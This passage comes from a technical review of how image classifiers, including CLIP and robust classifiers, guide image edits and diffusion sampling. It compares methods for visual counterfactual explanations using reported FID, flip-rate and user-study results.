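For ImageNet, Jiang and colleagues used only 100 categories at 64 × 64 pixels, and their model reached 63.02% accuracy and 32.40% robust accuracy. They show generated examples at that size but report no FID. *Joint Discriminative-Generative Modeling via Dual Adversarial Training* (Yin, Zhang and colleagues, 2025) also aims to combine classification and generation in one model.

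### Editing towards a caption

Edits guided by an ImageNet classifier can target only its thousand categories. With CLIP, the target can be any caption, because CLIP turns pictures and text into lists of numbers, and an edit can raise the similarity between the two. But ordinary CLIP's gradient looks meaningless. Ganz and Elad (2023), in *CLIPAG*, fixed this with a short round of adversarial training on CLIP's image network, leaving the text network unchanged. They used a small L2 budget of 1.5, or about 1 grey level per pixel value, because they wanted aligned gradients more than robustness and a small budget was less likely to damage what CLIP had already learned.

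Ganz and Elad tested the result in CLIPDraw, a program that adjusts the curves of a drawing to match a caption. CLIPDraw normally averages over random crops and distortions of the drawing, because without them it tends to produce unrecognizable pictures. They made drawings for 100 captions, then checked how often another CLIP network picked the right caption.

| Guide | Without random distortions | With random distortions |
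| --- | --- | --- |
| Ordinary CLIP | 1% | 70% |
| Robust CLIP | 32% | 72% |

Robust training helped greatly on its own, but made little difference when the distortions were also used. A second judging network showed a larger benefit from robust training with the distortions, 52% against 31%. Ganz and Elad also restyled photographs to match a caption, and judged the results by eye. Ordinary CLIP failed at this without an additional network trained for each picture, while robust CLIP gave much better results.

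Ganz and Elad then generated pictures directly in pixel space, starting from a low-resolution random picture that already matched the caption fairly well. For captions from MS-COCO, a set of everyday photographs, the FID was 42.3. GLIDE, an early diffusion model about 40 times as large, scored 12.2. Ganz and Elad suggest that their pictures scored worse because they were too colourful and artistic. Their method still used random distortions, and *Text-to-Image Generation Via Energy-Based CLIP* (2024) argues that it needed them because the gradients don't carry enough information for realistic pictures. The 2024 paper also says the results are often unrealistic.

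### Is robust training necessary?

Fort and Whitaker (2025), in *Direct Ascent Synthesis*, produced recognizable pictures with ordinary CLIP networks and no robust training. Their method extends the multi-resolution trick that Fort and Lakshminarayanan had used for the Cambridge buildings. Instead of adjusting pixels directly, it writes the picture as a sum of components:

x = ½ + ½ tanh( P₁ + P₂ + … + P₂₂₄ )

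P_r is a picture of r × r pixels, enlarged to 224 × 224 before it is added. P₁ sets one colour for the whole picture, while P₂₂₄ can change each pixel separately. The tanh function keeps the values between 0 and 1. The program adjusts all the components together for 100 steps. At each step, it averages the gradient over 32 randomly shifted, noisy copies and three CLIP networks.

Fort and Whitaker say that they lack a full theory of why this works, but a rough calculation suggests part of the reason. The gradient for a coarse value is approximately the sum of the gradients of the pixels it covers. If each of n pixels has the same useful gradient m plus independent noise of size s, the sum has a useful part of n·m and noise of about √n·s. For a 16 × 16 block, the useful part grows 256-fold and the noise only 16-fold. If a standard network's gradient contains a faint trace of the target, as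 the experiments with human observers suggested, summing over pixels would make that trace larger relative to the noise.

In one comparison, changing pixels directly gave noise, adding the random copies and multiple networks gave some structure, and only the full method gave a coherent picture. The method could also add snow to a photograph of a road or put a volcano in the background while keeping the layout.

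A classifier can therefore guide a meaningful edit without robust training, but the method replaces that training with other constraints. Averaging over noisy copies gives the gradient of a smoothed classifier. Smoothing is a mild form of robustness, and Ganz and Elad found that it somewhat improved ordinary CLIP's gradients on its own. The coarse components favour large, smooth changes over fine grain. In Gaziv and colleagues' experiment, which used plain pixel steps and a fixed L2 budget, edits from a standard network left people's choices unchanged, while edits from robust networks redirected most of them.

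There is also much less evidence for Direct Ascent Synthesis. Fort and Whitaker show example pictures but report no FID scores or viewer ratings, and they set no limit on the size of an edit. They note that the pictures have the same balance of coarse and fine detail as natural photographs, but a meaningless blur could have that too. Some CLIP networks worked badly for no obvious reason. An ordinary ImageNet classifier might not do as well as CLIP, which learned from hundreds of millions of captioned pictures. A fair test would compare both kinds of network on the same photographs, with the same limit on edit size and the same viewers.

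### Faults that keep coming back

The most persistent fault is that texture changes more readily than shape. An edit turns a horse into a zebra by adding stripes to the same body. Adding stripes takes only local changes, each of which can immediately raise the target class's logit. Lengthening a neck would require erasing it in one place and redrawing it in another, and the intermediate images may score lower than the original.

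Repeated parts are common too, as in Kaur and colleagues' overlapping solar dishes. An ImageNet classifier is trained to identify objects without counting them, so adding a second dish can raise the logit further. Fort and Whitaker discouraged overlapping pictures by steering the image away from the phrase "multiple exposure". They also steered it away from "Optical Character Recognition", because following CLIP's gradient otherwise tended to add the caption's text to the picture.

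Colours often become too strong. Boreiko and colleagues saw this in single pixels under the L1 norm, and Ganz and Elad saw it across whole pictures. Backgrounds change along with the object, partly because of the choice of norm and partly because the classifier has learned to use them, as with the blue sky behind the horses.

The largest of these pictures are 224 × 224 pixels, and a 12-megapixel phone photograph has about 240 times as many. The FID scores, 36.0 for ImageNet categories, 42.3 for MS-COCO captions and 27.42 for CIFAR-10, come from different datasets, so they can't be used to rank the methods. A classifier can be confident about a picture with any of these faults, so taking more steps won't necessarily remove them. Editing through a diffusion model addresses this by adding a separate estimate of what real pictures look like.

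## How does a classifier steer a diffusion model's edit?

A diffusion model's score moves a picture towards realism, which even an ideal classifier's gradient doesn't do. Dhariwal and Nichol (2021), in *Diffusion Models Beat GANs on Image Synthesis*, added the two and called the method classifier guidance. They used it to generate new pictures, and other researchers soon adapted it to edit existing ones.

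### The guided sampling rule

Write x_t for the picture at noise level t, where t = 0 means a clean picture and t = T means almost pure noise. At each step, Dhariwal and Nichol replace the diffusion model's score with

guided score = ∇ log p(x_t) + s · ∇ log p(y | x_t)

The first term comes from the diffusion model. The second is the classifier's gradient for the target category y, multiplied by the guidance scale s. With an ideal classifier and s = 1, the sum is exactly the score of pictures in category y, by the score identity given earlier.

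The program then has to produce the next, slightly less noisy picture. The diffusion model outputs a mean μ and a variance Σ for it, and guidance shifts the mean:

x_{t−1} = μ + s · Σ · ∇ log p(y | x_t) + random noise of variance Σ

Dhariwal and Nichol derive the shift by multiplying the diffusion model's distribution for the next picture by the classifier's probability. They treat the logarithm of that probability as linear near μ, which makes the probability itself an exponential. Multiplying a bell curve by an exponential moves its centre and leaves its width unchanged. The approximation is good only if each step is small, so the method needs many steps, and they mostly used 250 for ImageNet.

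Suppose a step has variance 0.01 and the gradient for one pixel value is 2. With s = 1, the shift is 0.02, a fifth of the random noise's standard deviation of 0.1. Over 100 steps, shifts in the same direction add up to 2, while the random noise partly cancels and typically adds up to about 1. Guidance therefore works only if the gradient keeps roughly the same direction from step to step.

### What the guidance scale trades away

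Multiplying the gradient by a scale s has the same effect as raising the classifier's probability to the power s. If the classifier gives one picture a probability of 0.9 and another 0.6, guidance favours the first by 1.5 to 1 when s = 1, and by about 58 to 1 when s = 10. A high scale therefore concentrates the results on pictures to which the classifier gives a probability near 1.

The table gives Dhariwal and Nichol's results for 256 × 256 ImageNet pictures. Precision is the share of generated pictures that fall in the region occupied by real ones, and recall is the share of real pictures that fall in the region occupied by generated ones. Some of the diffusion models also took the category label as input.

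| Diffusion model | Guidance scale | FID | Precision | Recall |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Without labels | none | 26.21 | 0.61 | 0.63 |
| Without labels | 1 | 33.03 | 0.56 | 0.65 |
| Without labels | 10 | 12.00 | 0.76 | 0.44 |
| With labels | none | 10.94 | 0.69 | 0.63 |
| With labels | 1 | 4.59 | 0.82 | 0.52 |
| With labels | 10 | 9.11 | 0.88 | 0.32 |

A scale of 1 should be enough in theory, but when the diffusion model had no labels, the finished pictures didn't look like the intended category, even though the classifier gave them a probability of about 50% for it. At a scale of 10, the probability rose to nearly 100% and the pictures did match the category. Real classifiers' gradients are evidently not ideal, and a larger scale partly makes up for that.

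It also reduces variety, as the recall column shows. That may not matter to someone editing a single photograph, who needs only one good result. A large scale can also outweigh the diffusion model's estimate of what looks real, which matters more for editing. Vaeth, Kumar and colleagues (2025), in *Diffusion Classifier Guidance for Non-robust Classifiers*, generated pictures of women's faces at many scales. As the scale rose, the pictures first became more like real photographs of women, then less like them.

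### From generating to editing

To edit a photograph x₀, the program adds noise to it, but only part of the way, and then runs the guided denoising from there. The noisy version is

x_t = √a_t · x₀ + √(1 − a_t) · noise

where a_t falls from 1 towards 0 as t increases. With the noise schedule that Vaeth and colleagues used for their 400-step model, the photograph's weight √a_t works out at 0.88 after a quarter of the steps, 0.60 halfway and 0.13 at the end. The noise has weights of 0.48, 0.80 and 0.99 at the same points.

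The starting noise level determines how much of the original the edit can replace. With little noise, the outlines are still visible, so the denoiser restores them and the guidance mostly changes texture. A lot of noise obscures the outlines, so the guidance can act before shapes have formed. This should help it change shapes, which pixel edits do badly. But the denoiser also has to regenerate the background, which may then no longer match the photograph.

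Augustin, Boreiko and colleagues (2022), in *Diffusion Visual Counterfactual Explanations*, settled on starting halfway, at step 100 of 200. Because that much noise hides a good deal of the photograph, they also added a penalty on the L1 distance d from the original. Their shift of the mean is

Σ · ‖μ‖ · ( C_c · ĝ_class − C_d · ĝ_dist )

where ĝ_class and ĝ_dist are the gradients of log p(y) and of the distance d, each rescaled to length 1, and C_c and C_d are fixed weights. Rescaling means that the same weights suit different photographs and classifiers. An earlier method called Blended Diffusion used the raw gradients. When Augustin and colleagues tried to turn a weasel into a guinea pig with it, the classifier's final confidence ranged from 5% to 97% across six settings. Their own method reached 100% with C_c = 0.1 and C_d = 0.15, the weights they also used for the other photographs in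 the comparison.

The penalty, which pulls the picture back to the original, has the larger weight, but the classifier can still outweigh it in places because the classifier's gradient varies in size across the picture, while the gradient of an L1 distance has about the same size at every changed value. If we ignore the effect of passing the gradients through the denoiser, then with these weights the classifier outweighs the penalty only where its gradient is more than 1.5 times its own root-mean-square value. Elsewhere the penalty keeps the photograph as it was. This is probably why Augustin and colleagues found that the L1 distance gives sparse changes.

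The log-probability gradient normally shrinks once the classifier is confident. Rescaling it to a fixed length has the side effect that it keeps steering the edit until the last step.

### Why ordinary classifiers fail on noisy pictures

The rule uses the classifier's gradient at x_t, a noisy picture, but ordinary classifiers train on clean pictures. Vaeth and colleagues tested a small network that labels faces as female or not, using 64 × 64 photographs of celebrities. Its accuracy fell to chance before a quarter of the noise steps had been added, when the photograph still had a weight of at least 0.88 in the noisy picture.

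Vaeth and colleagues also measured how much the gradient changes between neighbouring noise levels. They added the same noise pattern at two adjacent strengths and divided the difference between the two gradients by the distance between the two pictures. The result was far higher for the ordinary classifier than for one trained on noisy pictures. The ordinary classifier's shifts keep changing direction, so they don't add up to a feature. When they used it to guide a diffusion model, the shifts pushed the pictures so far off course that the denoiser couldn't correct them, and no usable faces came out.

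(Vaeth and colleagues call the classifier trained on noise "robust". It had no adversarial training, so the term "noise-trained" is clearer here.)

### Classifiers trained on noise, and on attacks

Dhariwal and Nichol avoided the problem by training their classifier on pictures with the same mixture of noise levels that the diffusion model uses, and by giving it the noise level t as an input. The textbook *Generative Models* (2026) still presents this as the standard recipe. However, a new diffusion model or a new set of categories may require a new classifier. The method also can't show what an existing classifier responds to, because the noise-trained classifier is a different network.

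Training a classifier on noisy pictures makes it accurate on them but doesn't guarantee a good gradient. *Classifier-Free Diffusion Guidance* (2022) points out that guided sampling resembles an adversarial attack on the guiding classifier. If so, guidance might improve scores such as the FID, which rely on another classifier, without improving the pictures.

Kawar, Ganz and Elad (2022), in *Enhancing Diffusion-Based Image Synthesis with Robust Classifier Guidance*, therefore added adversarial training. They added noise at a random level to each training picture, then ran up to seven steps of projected gradient descent on the noisy picture with an L2 budget of 0.5. The attack stopped as soon as the classifier gave a wrong answer, because a full attack on an already noisy picture can be too hard to learn from early in training.

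One of their arguments for doing this is weaker than they suggest. They cite Srinivas and Fleuret's logit shift, but it cancels in the log-probability gradient that guidance uses. The tiny rapid ripple does affect that gradient, so a low training loss still doesn't guarantee a useful gradient.

Kawar and colleagues tested the classifier by generating 50,000 ImageNet pictures at 128 × 128 pixels, using the best guidance scale they knew of for each guiding classifier.

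| Guide | FID | Precision | Recall |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| None | 5.91 | 0.70 | 0.65 |
| Noise-trained classifier | 2.97 | 0.78 | 0.59 |
| Noise-trained and adversarially trained classifier | 2.85 | 0.82 | 0.56 |

Most of the improvement in FID comes from using any guide, and adversarial training adds a little more. The robust guide's lower recall is partly due to its higher scale, 1 instead of 0.5. When both guides used a scale of 1, the robust one had higher precision (0.82 against 0.80) and recall (0.56 against 0.53). On CIFAR-10 the best FIDs were nearly the same, 7.58 with the robust guide and 7.62 with the non-robust one.

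They also showed people 200 pairs of pictures and asked which picture in each pair was more realistic and closer to the category name. The two pictures in a pair had the same category and starting noise but were made with different guides. About 25 people judged each pair. More people chose the robust guide's picture in 61.5% of the pairs and the other guide's in 31.5%, counting even the narrowest majority as a win. Of the 5,018 individual answers, 40.4% favoured the robust guide, 32.4% favoured the other, and the rest were "same".

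So people had a modest preference for robust guidance. The experiment probably understates what aligned gradients can do. The diffusion model already received the category label, so the classifier only had to refine images that were heading toward the right category. The comparison classifier had also been trained on noisy images, which Kaur and colleagues found is enough to produce some alignment. Neither condition applies when someone edits a photograph with an ordinary classifier and a diffusion model that receives no label.

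### Taking the gradient at the predicted clean picture

Another approach is to remove the noise before the classifier gets the picture. At every step, the diffusion model estimates the noise ε in x_t, and solving the noising formula for x₀ gives a one-step prediction of the clean picture:

x̂₀ = ( x_t − √(1 − a_t) · ε ) / √a_t

The program feeds x̂₀ to the classifier and differentiates the output with respect to x_t, so the gradient must also pass back through the diffusion model, which takes much more memory. Another method, DiME, takes more computation because it runs the remaining denoising steps to get a finished picture every time it needs a gradient. It needs around 1,800 steps per edited picture, according to *Concept-based Visual Counterfactual Explanations with Diffusion Models* (Oueslati, Kirilenko and colleagues, 2026).

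Passing the gradient back through the denoiser may also improve it by doing some of the filtering that adversarial training does inside a robust classifier. If the denoiser removes a certain pattern of grain from x_t, adding that grain can't change x̂₀ or the classifier's output, so the combined gradient doesn't include that pattern.

In Vaeth and colleagues' tests, this brought the ordinary classifier's accuracy on noisy faces back up, but its gradient still changed more between steps than the noise-trained classifier's. They therefore smoothed it with a moving average:

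v ← 0.99 · v + 0.01 · g

where g is the new gradient and v is the direction that the sampler follows. The average starts at zero, and they deliberately left out the usual correction for this. If g stayed constant, v would reach only about 10% of it after 10 steps and 63% after 100. The earliest gradients come from pictures that are almost pure noise, so it makes sense to give them little influence.

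With both changes, the ordinary classifier guided the diffusion model successfully. On the 64 × 64 faces, its pictures of women were closer to real photographs of women than those made with the noise-trained guide, with an FID of 13.9 for that category. On 256 × 256 faces, using a diffusion model that other researchers had trained, the guiding classifier classified over 99% of the results as female. Because the same classifier guided and assessed the results, this figure can't rule out adversarial examples. The FID for the female category also improved by 7.52 points, which is better evidence, though Vaeth and colleagues calculated it from only 1,024 pictures.

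These experiments generated faces from pure noise. An edit that starts partway through denoising has fewer steps to build up the average, so it would need a larger scale or a shorter memory.

Augustin and colleagues had less success with the predicted clean picture on ImageNet. They guided edits with an ordinary Swin Transformer, and the photographs hardly changed. One edit of a ladybird towards "weevil" reached 99% confidence without meaningfully changing the picture. They didn't smooth the gradients, but the task was also harder. An ImageNet classifier has a thousand categories, and a penalty on distance favors the smallest change that works, and for an ordinary classifier that change is adversarial.

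### Cone projection

Augustin and colleagues solved this by adding a robust classifier as a second guide. They couldn't simply replace the ordinary classifier, called the target classifier below, because they wanted edits that explain it. They start from the robust classifier's gradient and leave it unchanged if it is within 30 degrees of the target classifier's gradient. Otherwise, they project it onto the nearest edge of the cone of directions within that limit.

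Two dimensions are enough to follow the calculation. Let the target classifier's gradient point along the horizontal axis, and let the robust gradient w have length 1 and point 80 degrees away from it:

w = (cos 80°, sin 80°) ≈ (0.17, 0.98)

The nearest edge of the cone has the direction

u = (cos 30°, sin 30°) ≈ (0.87, 0.50)

The angle between w and u is 80 − 30 = 50 degrees, so the projection of w onto u has length cos 50° ≈ 0.64:

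projected gradient = 0.64 · u ≈ (0.56, 0.32)

The robust gradient keeps 64% of its length, but this doesn't affect the edit because Augustin and colleagues then rescale the result to length 1, keeping only its direction, u. A small step along u raises the target classifier's log-probability at cos 30° ≈ 87% of the fastest possible rate, and the robust classifier's log-probability at 64% of its fastest rate.

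Augustin and colleagues say that the projected direction always raises the target classifier's log-probability, but their formula guarantees this only if the two gradients are less than 120 degrees apart. At larger angles, the projection has a negative length and points the wrong way. This should be rare, because two unrelated directions in a space with so many dimensions are almost exactly 90 degrees apart.

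Farid, Schrodi and colleagues (2023), in *Latent Diffusion Counterfactual Explanations*, found that the robust classifier confounds the edits, so a change in the picture may not reflect the target classifier. If the two gradients are 90 degrees apart, a vector on the edge of the 30-degree cone gets 25% (sin² 30°) of its squared length from the robust classifier's gradient and 75% from the target classifier's. If the target classifier's part looks like noise and the denoiser removes much of it, most of the visible change may come from the robust classifier. This would explain why *Diffusion-based Visual Counterfactual Explanations* (2023) reports meaningful edits even when the target classifier was random.

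The method also needs a robust classifier for the kind of image being edited, which may not exist outside ImageNet. *Generating Realistic Counterfactuals for Retinal Fundus and OCT Images using Diffusion Models* (2023) describes its use on eye scans. Guided by an ordinary classifier alone, the diffusion model could remove the lesions of diabetic eye disease, but the lesions it added to healthy scans were hardly noticeable. With a robust classifier or the cone projection, the added lesions looked more realistic. Perhaps removing a lesion takes less guidance because the denoiser already tends to restore ordinary tissue.

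### Guidance without a classifier

*Classifier-Free Diffusion Guidance* does away with the separate classifier. During training, the diffusion model receives the category label for some pictures and a blank label for others, so one network learns both the class-conditional and the unconditional score. The guided score is then

∇ log p(x_t) + s · ( ∇ log p(x_t | y) − ∇ log p(x_t) )

The term in brackets comes from rearranging the score identity. This difference between the two scores stands in for a classifier's gradient, and researchers call it the diffusion model's implicit classifier. With s = 1, the formula reduces to the class-conditional score. Larger values of s exaggerate the features that distinguish the category from pictures in general. The label can also be a caption.

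Classifier-free guidance gets both scores from a model of what noisy pictures look like, so it doesn't need a second network trained on noisy images or adversarial examples. But it can only steer the edit toward labels or captions that the diffusion model learned. Kawar and colleagues note that a separate classifier lets people add categories later without retraining the diffusion model. Classifier-free guidance also can't show what a separate classifier responds to, because it doesn't use one.

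Farid and colleagues combined the two kinds of guidance. They divide the target classifier's gradient into patches and measure the angle between each patch and the matching patch of the implicit classifier's gradient. If the angle is above a threshold, they set the target classifier's patch to zero. This method uses the diffusion model instead of a robust classifier to reject meaningless directions, so nobody has to train a robust classifier on similar data. Unlike the cone projection, this filter only removes parts of the target classifier's gradient.

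They also work in a compressed space. An autoencoder converts the picture to a smaller array of numbers, the diffusion model edits that array, and a decoder turns it back into a picture and fills in the fine detail. Compression alone doesn't prevent adversarial changes. When Farid and colleagues followed the classifier's gradient in the compressed space without a diffusion model, they got only imperceptible changes. In *DocVCE*, Saifullah, Agne and colleagues (2025) saw adversarial examples even with a diffusion model when they edited scanned documents, so they adopted the patch filter to prevent them.

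### Robust guidance in 2026

Oueslati and colleagues still describe the main weakness of classifier guidance as its need for a classifier that works on noisy pictures. They build the classifier into the diffusion model instead. A layer in the middle of the denoising network predicts concepts that people can name, and the user edits a picture by switching these concepts on or off.

Adversarially trained guides have a different use in flow models, which are closely related to diffusion models. A flow model also turns noise into a picture, but it follows a smooth path with a learned velocity and adds no random noise along the way. This path is at least approximately reversible. Bojan, Sellam and colleagues (2026), in *Correcting Flows with Marginal Matching*, use this to find where the model goes wrong. They run the flow backwards from real pictures and record the intermediate stages. Running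 it forwards from any of those stages should lead back to a real picture, so these are the stages a newly generated picture should pass through.

They then train a classifier to distinguish these stages from the ones the model reaches when it starts from noise. During generation, they occasionally take a step along the classifier's gradient, towards the stages that came from real pictures. They train the classifier adversarially, for the reasons Kawar and colleagues gave, and add a penalty that trains it so that its gradient points from a slightly noised picture back to the original. Extra correction steps gave inconsistent results without the adversarial training, and the gradients were too small to help without the penalty.

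Five corrections improved the FID on CIFAR-10 from 4.34 to 3.47 and raised the number of network evaluations only from 40 to 50. Bojan and colleagues also trained a score model on the same stages, which reached a slightly better FID of 3.38 with 43 evaluations. They used only the score model for their larger experiment on 64 × 64 ImageNet images. The robust classifier here separates two kinds of intermediate picture, rather than classes such as cats and dogs, and nobody used it to edit a photograph.

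## How good are diffusion-based edits, and how much of them comes from the classifier?

When a diffusion model helps edit an image, some of what people see in the result comes from the diffusion model. This doesn't matter if the goal is only a good picture, but most of the methods below aim to produce visual counterfactuals, which are supposed to explain the classifier. A realistic edit can mislead people about the classifier if another network produced most of the changes.

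### Validity, closeness and realism

Augustin and colleagues set three requirements for a visual counterfactual. The classifier should give the target category a high probability (validity), the picture should change no more than the new category requires (closeness), and the result should look natural (realism). A random photograph of the target category is valid and realistic but not close. An adversarial perturbation can meet all three requirements, because it changes the classifier's answer with noise too faint to see. To exclude such perturbations, Augustin and colleagues also require the change to be meaningful, which none of the usual scores measures directly.

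The usual measure of validity is the flip rate, the share of edited pictures that the classifier assigns to the target category. Researchers measure how close an edited picture is to the original with a norm, with LPIPS, or by comparing the features another network computes for each. For faces, they often check whether a face-recognition network still identifies the same person. Jeanneret, Simon and Jurie (2023), in *Adversarial Counterfactual Visual Explanations*, found this check too coarse. Two methods scored 98.3% and 99.9% on it, but the average similarity between the original and edited faces was 0.73 and 0.87, respectively.

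The standard measure of realism is FID, although it is biased towards edits that change little. To reduce this bias, Jeanneret and colleagues used a variant they call sFID, for which they split the photographs into two halves, edited one half, compared it with the other, and averaged the scores over ten such splits. The two measures can rank methods differently. For edits that changed a person's apparent age, one version of their method beat the older method DiME on FID (16.4 against 18.7) but narrowly lost on sFID (28.2 against 27.8).

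People can judge meaning and realism directly, but studies that ask them to have been small. *Diffusion-based Visual Counterfactual Explanations* criticizes evaluations for varying from paper to paper and often consisting of a few example pictures and a small user study. Augustin and colleagues asked 20 people which descriptions fitted each edited picture. All the edits used the same robust ResNet-50, so the diffusion method didn't need its cone projection.

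| Method | Average L2 change | Target confidence | FID | Meaningful | Realistic | Subtle |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Augustin and colleagues, diffusion | 48 | 93.2% | 17.6 | 62.0% | 34.7% | 45.0% |
| Boreiko and colleagues, pixels only | 26 | 94.5% | 25.6 | 48.4% | 24.6% | 50.6% |
| Blended Diffusion | 108 | 82.5% | 27.9 | 38.7% | 52.2% | 31.0% |

Blended Diffusion had the worst FID, but participants called its pictures realistic more often than those of any other method. Augustin and colleagues explain that participants rated realism whether or not the picture showed the target category. Blended Diffusion sometimes replaced the photograph with a different one, which can look natural. Augustin and colleagues' own method made more meaningful edits than the pixel method but changed the photographs more, and participants called only about a third of its pictures realistic.

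### Results on faces

Jeanneret and colleagues edit a picture with projected gradient descent, but pass it through a diffusion model before it reaches the classifier. With F for this filter, t for the target category and d for a distance, they minimize

L(F(x′), t) + λ · d(x′, x)

The filter adds a little noise and removes it, so the edit has to rely on features that survive denoising. The next step is to mark the areas that changed most and have the diffusion model redraw the picture so that everything outside them matches the original. The method does not need a robust classifier.

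*CLEAR* (Zeng, Guo and colleagues, 2026) compares it with later methods on CelebA-HQ, a collection of celebrity portraits, using a standard classifier of smiles and age. The CLEAR method edits a compressed version of the picture with a flow model. MaskDiME (2026) is a faster version of DiME that confines the edit to a mask, and RCSB (2025) also restricts the edit to a region. Lower is better in every column except the flip rate.

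| Method | Smile, flip rate | Smile, FID | Smile, sFID | Age, sFID |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| DiME | 97.0% | 18.1 | 27.7 | 27.8 |
| Jeanneret and colleagues, L1 distance | 95.0% | 3.21 | 20.2 | 21.7 |
| Farid and colleagues, text version | not reported | 13.6 | 25.8 | 25.6 |
| RCSB | 98.9% | 3.04 | 20.0 | 27.3 |
| MaskDiME | 99.4% | 2.51 | 18.1 | 19.4 |
| Zeng and colleagues | 99.6% | 2.18 | 17.4 | 19.0 |

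DiME's FID for smiles is about eight times the newest method's, but its sFID is only 1.6 times as high. Much of the apparent progress therefore seems to come from leaving more of the photograph unchanged, which is useful but doesn't make a new smile look more realistic. Zeng and colleagues paste the original pixels back outside the edited area, and without this step their FID rises from 2.18 to 3.52.

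In their comparison, the method ran 2.5 times as fast as MaskDiME and 58 times as fast as DiME on the smile task.

### Results on ImageNet

For ImageNet, the same comparison uses a standard ResNet-50 and three pairs of categories, edited in both directions. One of the categories, sorrel, is a reddish-brown horse. FastDiME is another faster version of DiME. *From Visual Explanations to Counterfactual Explanations with Latent Diffusion* (Luu, Le and colleagues, 2025) proposes a method described below. Each cell gives the flip rate, then the FID.

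| Method | Sorrel and zebra | Persian and Egyptian cat | Cougar and cheetah |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| DiME | 0%, 222.9 | 0%, 322.8 | 0%, 268.2 |
| FastDiME | 14%, 96.5 | 20%, 193.6 | 18%, 133.0 |
| Jeanneret and colleagues, L2 distance | 81%, 67.7 | 97%, 107.3 | 95%, 74.1 |
| Augustin and colleagues | 57.8%, 33.1 | 98.5%, 46.6 | 99%, 46.9 |
| Farid and colleagues, class version | 88%, 84.2 | 99%, 102.7 | 100%, 71.0 |
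| MaskDiME | 99.7%, 32.5 | 100%, 36.2 | 100%, 37.4 |
| Luu and colleagues, better version | 98%, 33.0 | 100%, 27.4 | 99.5%, 23.3 |
| RCSB | 94.7%, 8.0 | 100%, 23.0 | 100%, 17.2 |
| Zeng and colleagues | 99.9%, 24.3 | 100%, 26.7 | 100%, 21.6 |

Since 2025 the best methods have changed the classifier's prediction almost every time, so the flip rate no longer distinguishes them. RCSB has the lowest FID for all three pairs, but Zeng and colleagues' method beat it on faces.

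DiME's zeros may be due more to its settings than to the method itself. When Jeanneret and colleagues ran DiME on CelebA-HQ with its default settings, the flip rate was 41%, and raising the guidance scale increased it to 97%. Researchers who compare their own method with others can easily tune the others too little.

All three pairs consist of similar categories, so the tests are easier than they would be with randomly chosen categories. Most of the older methods had more difficulty with horses and zebras than with the two breeds of cat. Augustin and colleagues also chose targets close to the original category in WordNet, a database that groups words by meaning. They turned one kind of wolf into another, a pirate ship into a liner, and mashed potato into guacamole. None of these tests involved unlike objects, such as a horse and a teapot. Jeanneret and colleagues argue that choosing a target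 without considering the photograph is unsound, because an ImageNet classifier also uses the surroundings.

### How large the changes are

None of these results shows a diffusion method keeping its edits within a small, stated norm. Augustin and colleagues penalize distance but don't cap it. Their average L2 change of 48 corresponds to about 28 grey levels per value on a 256 × 256 picture, more than the 20 levels at which Gaziv and colleagues' edits redirected most people's answers. Jeanneret and colleagues also penalize distance but set no bound on the attack. Boreiko and colleagues' pixel method has a fixed limit, but it needs a robust classifier.

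Zeng and colleagues limit the area of the edit instead. They select the 5% of pixels most relevant to a smile, or 30% for ImageNet, keep the largest connected patch and add a small margin. If every value in 30% of a 256 × 256 picture changes by a quarter of the full range, the L2 size is

0.25 × √(0.3 × 196,608) ≈ 61

An edit can therefore be confined to one region and still be very large by the standards of robustness research.

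### Flips without a meaningful change

Even with a diffusion model, an edit can change the classifier's answer without meaningfully changing the picture, because adversarial examples also exist among realistic pictures. In *Towards Desiderata-Driven Design of Visual Counterfactual Explainers*, Bender, Herrmann and colleagues (2025) warn that a search for the smallest realistic change may find a local irregularity in the classifier's output, from which we learn little about how the classifier behaves in general.

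They therefore train a second network to copy the classifier's predictions on perturbed and blended images, which gives the copy a smoother gradient. The edit follows this gradient through a diffusion model and stops when the original classifier's prediction changes. This resembles using a robust classifier as a helper, but the copy is trained on the original classifier's predictions instead of the correct labels. The copy could still respond to different features from the original.

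Bender and Morik (2026), in *Visual Disentangled Diffusion Autoencoders*, use a "non-adversarial flip rate" to measure how often edits change the classifier's decision without being adversarial. An edit counts only if it also changes the prediction of a second network, trained from scratch to copy the classifier's decisions. A perturbation that depends on the original network's exact parameters should fail this test, but some adversarial examples fool several networks and could pass.

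The simplest experiment uses artificial pictures in which the right answer depends on the brightness of a small square. In 98% of the training pictures, the brightness of the background also matches the answer. The experiment retrains the classifier using each method's edits and measures how much of the gap to perfect accuracy this closes. The test set gives pictures with misleading backgrounds the same weight as the others.

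| Method | Non-adversarial flip rate | Accuracy gap closed |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Jeanneret and colleagues | 0% | 0% |
| DiME | 6% | 0% |
| FastDiME | 6.5% | 8.8% |
| Bender and colleagues | 36% | 88.8% |
| Bender and Morik, best version | 17.5% | 82.6% |

Jeanneret and colleagues' method changed at least 95% of the classifier's answers on faces, but none of its flips counted here. The tasks are very different, though, and Bender helped to develop both of the methods that did well. I'd want to see the same measure on the ImageNet pairs before concluding that most flips there are adversarial. Even so, a flip rate of 100% is poor evidence of a meaningful edit.

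### Where the visible change comes from

Wang, Che and colleagues (2025), in *Back to the Feature*, raise a different objection to two leading methods. They argue that a counterfactual can be realistic and change the classifier's answer without reflecting how the classifier decides, because the visible change may come from something other than the classifier.

They first criticize the cone projection of Augustin and colleagues. Like Farid and colleagues, they object that the edits also depend on the robust classifier that helps guide them. The meaningful edits made with a random target classifier support this objection. Augustin and colleagues compared edits made for three ordinary classifiers and found that all three edits mostly changed the roof and towers when the target class was a church or a stupa, a Buddhist monument. The same robust classifier helped guide all three edits, so the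 similarity may have come from it. Differences between the edits are better evidence about the ordinary classifiers, provided the random noise was the same.

Wang and colleagues' other target is the method in *DiG-IN* (2023), by Augustin, Neuhaus and Hein, which uses the text-to-image model Stable Diffusion and no robust classifier. The method adjusts the starting noise and the encoded prompt until the classifier gives the target answer. *DiG-IN* applies it to ImageNet photographs, a classifier of car models, and facial attributes scored by a model related to CLIP. But the prompt includes the target category's name from the start, so if that name is "cheetah", Stable Diffusion can draw spots even if the classifier ignores them.

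One could estimate the classifier's contribution by running the generator with the same prompt but no classifier, and seeing how much of the edit remains. *DiG-IN* includes a similar comparison for a different task, generating pictures that strongly activate a single unit of a network. For highly specialized units, optimizing with the network's gradient worked much better than using a text prompt alone. But we can't infer from this result how much the gradient contributes to an edit from cougar to cheetah.

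Even without the prompt and the helper, the generator still influences the edit. Suppose a smile classifier responds only to the corners of the mouth. A diffusion model trained on real faces may also lift the cheeks and narrow the eyes, because those changes usually go together. A viewer would then wrongly conclude that the classifier uses all three.

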